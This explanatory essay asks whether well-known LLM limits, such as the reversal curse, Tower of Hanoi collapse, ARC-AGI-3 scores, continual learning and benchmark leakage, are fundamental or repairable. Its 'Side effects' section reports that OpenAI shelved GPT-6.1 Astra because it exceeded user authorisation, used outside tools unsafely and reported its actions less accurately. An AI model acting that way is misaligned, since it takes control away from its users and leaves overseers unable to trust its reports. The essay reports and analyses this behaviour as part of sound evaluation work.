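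Marcus called the reversal curse "a mighty persistent error that has endured for decades" and concluded that the field needed new mechanisms or a different approach. Several later papers also treated it as a fundamental failure of autoregressive models. The usual explanation, given in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), is that the training signal has a direction, so the sentence "A is B" trains the model to predict B from A but not A from B.

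Berglund and colleagues point out that people often write the same fact in both orders, so a model that learned "B is A" from "A is B" would be better at predicting text. The reversal curse is therefore not a limit of the training objective, though ordinary training doesn't produce a model that avoids it.

Other kinds of training do better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, got about 80% of them right on one of these tests, where Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names and other chosen phrases kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

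In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which part of such training makes it effective. One of their methods keeps an ordinary next-token model and changes only the training text, so that each sentence is preceded by a copy of itself with a gap. After reading "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model has to produce the sentence with the name in it. They compared this with training a network to fill the gaps by reading in both directions. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the name that comes first in the sentence.

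| Test | Network that reads both ways | Next-token model with gapped copies | First name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Standard next-token training scored close to zero on these tests. The first two columns don't compare the methods fairly, because their results on the last two tests come from different pretrained models. The last column is more informative, because a model learned to answer reversed questions only if its training sometimes made it predict the name that came first.

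Even then, the two directions seem to remain separate inside the network. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. They also found no simple shift from one to the other, of the kind that might lead from "king" to "queen". On this evidence, the model has stored the reverse as a second fact without learning that both sentences state the same one. The test could only detect linear links, so a more complicated one could still exist.

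### Teaching the reverse without showing it

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get models to answer reversed questions without training them on reversed facts. The researchers added sentences to the training data that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A one-billion-parameter model then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

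They prove that this can work in a one-layer transformer, where a table of weights connects each name in the input to each name in the output. Many tables fit the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the one with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure of a table's complexity. A simplified example with one couple shows the effect. Let the columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob:

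$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower left weight to 1, and the two identity sentences set the weights on the diagonal to 1. Nothing in the training data sets $x$, the weight that leads from Bob back to Alice. For $x$ up to 1, the nuclear norm is

$$\lVert M \rVert_* = \sqrt{5 - 2x + x^2}$$

This is 2.24 when $x$ is 0 and reaches its lowest value, 2, when $x$ is 1. The simplest table that fits the data therefore includes the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, the simplest table has only the forward link, and $x$ is 0.

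The full proof assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which real models do at best roughly. Another suggested sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", also comes close to stating the reversed fact, though it doesn't mention Bob. The result is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' result, because the identity sentences make the model predict "Alice" and the forward sentence alone never does.

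### Reversed questions in recent models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete the original passage, taking success as a sign that it had stored the fact, and then asked about the fact in both directions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the passage and 74% when it reversed that order.

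When the models could choose from several answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection but have trouble retrieving it in reverse. Letting GPT-5 reason first raised its score by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. A reasoning model could, for instance, think of several candidates and recognise the right one, as it does with multiple choice.

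These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 33%. Wikipedia's facts often appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so the test doesn't isolate facts that a model has seen in only one order. For such facts, experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the curse persists under standard training. Increasing model size doesn't solve the retrieval problem either. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but a growing share of the remaining errors concerned facts that it had stored and couldn't recall.

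The reversal curse is a practical limit, because changes to the training text can remove much of it from an ordinary next-token model. Marcus was right that more of the same training would not be enough, but the remedies so far have not required a new kind of mechanism.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of how reasoning models perform as puzzles get harder. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ discs takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255.

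The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight. They also wrote less reasoning on puzzles that were too hard for them.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took the study as support for an argument he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never, although a first-year student can write a program that solves both. Marcus conceded one weakness in the argument, that many people also fail with eight discs, but he replied that machines should be more reliable than people at such tasks, as calculators are.

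One objection was that the models didn't have room to write so many moves. The Apple researchers replied that the models failed well within their context limits. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255.

The collapse also doesn't look like the slow build-up of independent mistakes in LeCun's formula. Eight discs need about twice as many moves as seven, so a model that solved seven discs 75% of the time should, with a constant error rate per move, solve eight about $0.75^2$, or 56%, of the time.

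Other objections concerned the study's design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the starting positions had no solution. This is a serious flaw in those results, but it doesn't affect the results for the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. In its tests, several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, wrote programs to print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The programs were nearly always correct, and the models used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The paper calls these tests preliminary.

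The test shows that the models knew the method, which is unsurprising because the program is a standard exercise found all over the web. It doesn't show that they could carry out the method themselves. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors at Apple, told Marcus that the models did no better when the prompt supplied the method and they only had to follow it. This is the strongest part of Apple's case because it separates carrying out a plan from finding one.

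Later evidence makes it unlikely that models are permanently limited in carrying out simple steps. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in one go with at least 80% reliability. But addition is a different task from those in the Apple study, and neither that study nor the two replies covers models released after mid-2025.

A program is a good answer for a user who wants the puzzle solved, but Marcus thinks it confirms that networks need help from conventional algorithms. He and his critics agree on what the models did but disagree about whether solving a puzzle by writing a program for a computer to run counts as the model's own ability.

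### Unfamiliar games

Letter counting and the Tower of Hanoi are familiar tasks that a model can learn about from its training text. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is, and people can solve all of the games.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of minimal, provider-neutral conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. AI models had needed many more actions than a person to work out a game, and ARC Prize had expected that gap to last longer. But in another set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

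Those other runs, which produced the more widely quoted score of 99.9%, used a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The table shows Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

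| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. With no reasoning effort, there can't have been much hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came from keeping more of the earlier conversation.

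It is therefore misleading to compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as many reports did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and says that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

The headline of that article goes too far in the other direction, however. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's scores tripled when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Even if that gain carried over to ARC Prize's test, memory alone would have raised Sol's score from 7.8% to about 23%, still far below Astra's. The adapter lets a model keep what it has worked out but supplies no knowledge of the games, and Astra had worked out much more than Sol.

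The scores don't show what OpenAI changed between the two models. More reasoning clearly helped Astra under the Standard harness, apart from a dip at the low setting, but even without reasoning it scored more than four times Sol's 7.8%. The gain may come from a larger network, different training or both.

ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as compact models of each game, written in its own shorthand, that recorded where objects were and what each action would do. In a separate set-up that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened next. This partly answers LeCun's complaint that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their actions. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and a warehouse or a hospital ward is much less predictable. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

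### Learning after deployment

Astra's notes on a game do not change the network. Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so a user's correction on Monday does not change how the network responds to anyone on Tuesday. The ability to keep learning from experience is called *continual learning*.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the main obstacle, *catastrophic forgetting*. A network stores old and new learning in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago. The human brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

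Experts disagree about how hard the problem will be to solve. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

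Forgetting is less complete than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Post-training changes a model's weights but leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining intact. Liquid AI's training against loops even raised scores on standard tests. But developers choose the data for such training, run it once and test the result before release. Continual learning would require many small updates on whatever data users supply, with no chance to check each one.

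IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the ways to reduce forgetting into three groups. A developer can mix old training data with the new, limit changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on most, or add new capacity for new skills. Google's Nested Learning instead updates different parts of a network at different speeds. The fast parts handle the immediate context, while the deep layers hardly change. Google's prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer on tests of language modelling and common sense, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting.

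Goodhart also argued that companies might not want a complete solution, because customers trust a model partly for behaving consistently over time. A model that kept learning could behave differently for each user and create security problems. Fixed weights are therefore partly a commercial choice, which makes it harder to tell how much of the limit is technical.

Work on the problem continues outside language models. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), from November, describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and others that adapts while it plans, for example when an object weighs less than expected. It is designed for settings such as robotics. Neither this model nor Hope is the solution Douglas predicted, a language model in general use that retains what it learns from its work without losing older skills.

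For now, developers mostly work around the limit by storing notes outside the network and putting them back into the prompt. One advantage over changing the weights is that a model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can answer questions in both directions, while a model that learned the same fact through training may not. But someone has to select the notes, and a prompt can hold only so many. Notes work better for recording a customer's preferences than for teaching a skill that takes months of practice.

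### What helped in each case

These cases are famous, so they can't show how often claims of a fundamental limit turn out to be wrong. Critics tend to publicise failures that are easy to demonstrate, which are also easy for developers to test and work on. People may also retell a failed prediction more often than one that still holds. Estimating the rate would require a list of claims collected before anyone knew how they would turn out.

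| What helped most | Case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scale alone | None clearly | Size did not remove the reversal curse in GPT-3 |
| Targeted training | Reversal curse, for facts seen in one order | The two directions still seem to be stored separately |
| Reasoning at the time of use | Letter counting | Models that answer at once may still miscount |
| Reasoning at the time of use | Reversed questions about Wikipedia facts | A gap of about 2 points in GPT-5 |
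| A newer model, with reasoning | Unfamiliar games | 62.7% on the Standard harness, in games with fixed rules |
| Outside tools | Tower of Hanoi | Carrying out long solutions without a program |
| Nothing yet | Lasting learning after deployment | Notes in the prompt are a partial substitute |

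## Whether targeted training repairs a weakness or only its test cases

Targeted training removed much of the reversal curse and nearly all the looping in some small models. Researchers often infer from results like these that a fault was never fundamental. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A model showed a fault at some measured rate.
2. Developers trained the model with data or rewards aimed at that fault.
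3. The measured rate fell.
4. Therefore the fault was not fundamental.

The last step follows only if the training caused the fall, the test measures the fault itself, and the fall extends to inputs that the training did not cover. If all of this holds and the architecture stayed the same, the fault is not a limit of that architecture. It could still be a limit of computation, or of the pretraining objective if the targeted training came after pretraining.

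Suppose a developer trains a model on the letter counts of 5,000 English words, and its error rate on those words drops from 40% to zero. If its error rate on other words drops too, the model has learned something about counting letters. If that rate stays at 40%, the model has only memorised 5,000 answers, and a sceptic could still argue that the architecture can't learn to count.

### The patching objection

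Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, compares training LLMs to Ptolemaic astronomy, in which astronomers kept adding small circles (epicycles) to the planets' orbits to match their observed positions but never arrived at the law of gravity. He argues that LLMs learn the patterns in their data but often not the rule that produced them, so developers have to correct the resulting mistakes group by group, which he calls "a little whack-a-mole". He cites self-driving cars as a precedent. By 2019 Waymo had driven 10 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, whereas a person learns to drive with about 50 hours of instruction.

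The comparison with drivers shows that learning from cases is slow, but it may still succeed. Krishnan also cites research in which models predicted the orbits of planets without learning the law that governs them. He grants in a footnote that this shows only what the network learned from ordinary next-token training, and that the network might be able to represent the law.

The usual reply is that once targeted training covers enough different cases, a general rule fits them more easily than a long list of exceptions, so the model learns the rule and can handle cases it wasn't trained on. Krishnan partly agrees. He writes that models do sometimes find the underlying rule when their training covers enough of the world, but he thinks this is neither easy nor usual.

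If targeted training builds competence, a model should also improve on cases similar to those it was trained on, whereas merely patching the trained cases would leave its performance on similar ones unchanged. The kind of training also matters. In Wei and colleagues' abstention experiments, fine-tuning on examples damaged a model's ability to do school mathematics, while reinforcement learning preserved it.

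*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. The researchers fine-tuned models on worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. The solutions used only forward reasoning for some models, only backward reasoning for others, and a mixture for the rest. Reinforcement learning then extended the models' accuracy of about 80% to problems of six to nine steps, but only for the type of problem that suited a strategy the model had learned. On the other type, the single-strategy models hardly improved, and their overall accuracy levelled off at about 60% (forward) and 50% (backward). The models trained on both strategies did better because reinforcement learning could teach them which one to use. The training therefore helped with longer problems than those in the worked solutions, but it did not teach models a strategy they lacked.

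### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers have debated a larger version of this question since 2025. Some think that reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives a model new abilities, while others think it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. If the second group is right, this training can repair a fault only when the model already behaves correctly some of the time.

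Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A made-up example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

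| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but it can no longer solve problem B, which the original model would almost certainly solve within 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised a model's one-attempt accuracy on its training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

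Because a model with that many attempts might reach the right answer by luck, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the school problems it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. On harder competition problems, they found one for five out of six. The results were similar in programming, where guessing rarely passes a set of tests. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its reasoning, stayed clearly above its base model at every number of attempts, so it had learned something new from its teacher.

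Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. These are single-attempt scores, so they are compatible with both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, and interprets this as a modest gain in reasoning. It also examines 29 school problems that a base model got wrong under greedy decoding and its trained version got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which is unsurprising because its randomly sampled attempts at them were correct 23.5% of the time.

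The most detailed comparison is *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Yang compared each of 20 released models with the reasoning model it was trained from and split the change in one-attempt accuracy into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from answering before the token limit. *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once finished. *Reach* is the gain from problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped. The table gives the average change on physics problems, in percentage points, at the token limit used in training.

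| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose originals often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose originals usually finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach averaged only 0.3 points and never exceeded 2.1 on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Much of the gain from finishing also disappears when the original model gets a higher token limit. On one group of problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models got 68% right at that limit and the originals got 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the originals got 80%.

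Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. After more attempts and a closer reading, five of them still counted as problems that only a trained model could solve. The result depends on how reach is defined, though. A problem counts towards reach only if the model that failed to solve it finished all eight attempts. If unfinished attempts count as failures, one of the trained models, ProRL v2, gains 6.7 points. All the original models had also learned to reason from a teacher or from earlier training, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

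*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports another crossover. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's one-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model never solves. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. In each of three rounds, they therefore selected ten problems that the model solved only after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond what it could solve in 256. They trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, final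 pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, since the new material came from a teacher, but it took very few examples.

A third position is that the two sides are partly describing the same thing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving a model's performance on sub-tasks it can already do. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the task about once in a million attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would detect the ability. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. The training has only made each step more reliable, but the user now has a model that can do a task it practically never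 completed before. The evidence against new abilities comes mostly from contest and school problems, and it may not apply to the much longer tasks that agents now do.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated, but the narrower view is enough to explain many repairs of the faults in this dispute. A model that sometimes loops also sometimes finishes, and one that guesses can also write "I don't know", so reinforcement learning only has to make the better response more common. It cannot be expected to supply a fact or method that never appears in the model's attempts.

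### Familiar problems with a changed detail

A tester can check whether a model has learned a method or memorised an answer by altering a well-known problem. If the model fails when only the numbers in a word problem change, it had probably memorised the answer, since the method is still the same. Changing a condition so that the usual method no longer applies is a harder test, because the model has to detect the change.

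Hu and colleagues built 500 questions of the harder kind about everyday choices. They started with pairs of words that people strongly associate and had a GPT model write scenarios in which the tempting option fails a practical requirement, such as walking to a car wash when the car has to be there. None of the questions needs specialist knowledge.

| Model family | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.6% |
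| GPT | 8.8% |
| Claude | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | 36.4% |

DeepSeek made ten times as many mistakes as Gemini. Next-token generation can't easily explain a gap that wide, because all four models use it, so most of DeepSeek's errors look avoidable. The scores don't show why Gemini does so well. Google may have trained it on many puzzles of this type, in which case a sceptic would want to see it tested on a new type. A GPT model wrote the scenarios, so the wording may also have suited some models better than others.

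Error rates on altered questions are easiest to interpret next to the same model's error rates on the originals. If a model fails on 4% of the original questions and 16% of the altered ones, the alteration accounts for 12 percentage points. If it fails on 16% of both, the alteration made no difference, and the model is weak on the subject.

### Leaked and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, which could have meant that models were approaching a limit.

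OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Another task describes one fault, but its tests require fixes for three.

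Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so the test itself caused part of the models' apparent shortfall. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%, and a leading model at 80.9% would have had only about three points left to gain.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its benchmark score. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the task description did not require but that the model had learned from the software's later history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact task wording in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

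The audit covered tasks that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI also competes on these scores, but the tasks are public, so others can check its examples.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated from an audit that about 30% of the tasks are broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have such weak tests that an incomplete fix passes, so a faulty benchmark can inflate a score even if the model has not seen the answers.

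### Side effects

Even a real repair may make something else worse. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on a report in The Wall Street Journal, says the model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. But it was worse at staying within what the user had authorised. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at telling users what it had done.

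Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A link between the two changes is plausible, because rewarding a model for completing tasks can also train it to continue when it should stop and ask. But OpenAI has not established the cause, and the press reports contain no test scores. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, so it evidently expects further training to solve the problem.

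Side effects can also come and go during a single model's training. In the third of NVIDIA's training runs, described in *Scaling Up RL*, responses suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated its answer and failed to stop. The team penalised responses that did not end properly, and responses became shorter. At another point the model's programming scores fell sharply and recovered only after the team reset part of the training procedure. This looks a lot like Krishnan's whack-a-mole, although the finished model was better than the original in every area the team measured.

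More pretraining can make later repairs harder. In TWIML AI's interview *Is It Time to Rethink LLM Pre-Training?* (2025), Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University describes her work on *catastrophic overtraining*, in which additional pretraining data raises a model's benchmark scores but makes it harder to fine-tune for new tasks, so a developer who compared only those scores would choose the model that is harder to correct.

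### What a convincing test would include

If a developer claims to have trained a model to stop inventing legal citations, the test questions should be new, written by experts and kept private, as OpenAI recommends after its audit. They should also include subjects the training left out. If invented citations fall from 40% to 10% in law but only from 40% to 30% in medicine, a third of the improvement has carried over. People should check a sample of the grading, including answers marked as correct.

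The model could have reduced its errors by answering fewer questions or by learning more law. To check whether it instead became less likely to make things up, testers should compare versions that have similar accuracy and answer a similar share of questions. Versions of a reasoning model also need the same token limit. Yang advises setting it no lower than the limit used in training, since under a lower limit the trained model may score higher only because it writes less.

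The questions should cover several levels of difficulty. Cai and colleagues sort problems by how many attempts a model needs to solve them: 1, 2–8, 9–32, 33–256, or more than 256. Improvement in the lower groups suggests greater reliability, while improvement in the last group is better evidence of a new ability.

Testers should use one set of attempts to identify the problems the old model fails and a separate set to measure improvement. Otherwise they can mistake chance for a repair. If they select problems that the old model failed once, some will be problems it solves half the time, and about half of those will seem fixed on the next attempt even if the training changed nothing.

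To find side effects, the developer should list other properties of the model before training starts and measure them before and after. For an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra, the list would include how often it finishes a task, how often it exceeds its permissions and how accurately it reports its actions. The developer could also train a second copy of the model for just as long on unrelated material, to distinguish changes caused by the targeted data from those that any further training would cause.

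A developer could test the patching objection by adding subjects to the training one at a time, such as law, then medicine, then history, and testing after each addition on the same set of untrained subjects. If errors on the untrained subjects fall with each addition, the training is building a general competence. If those errors stay level while each newly trained subject improves, Krishnan is right about this fault.
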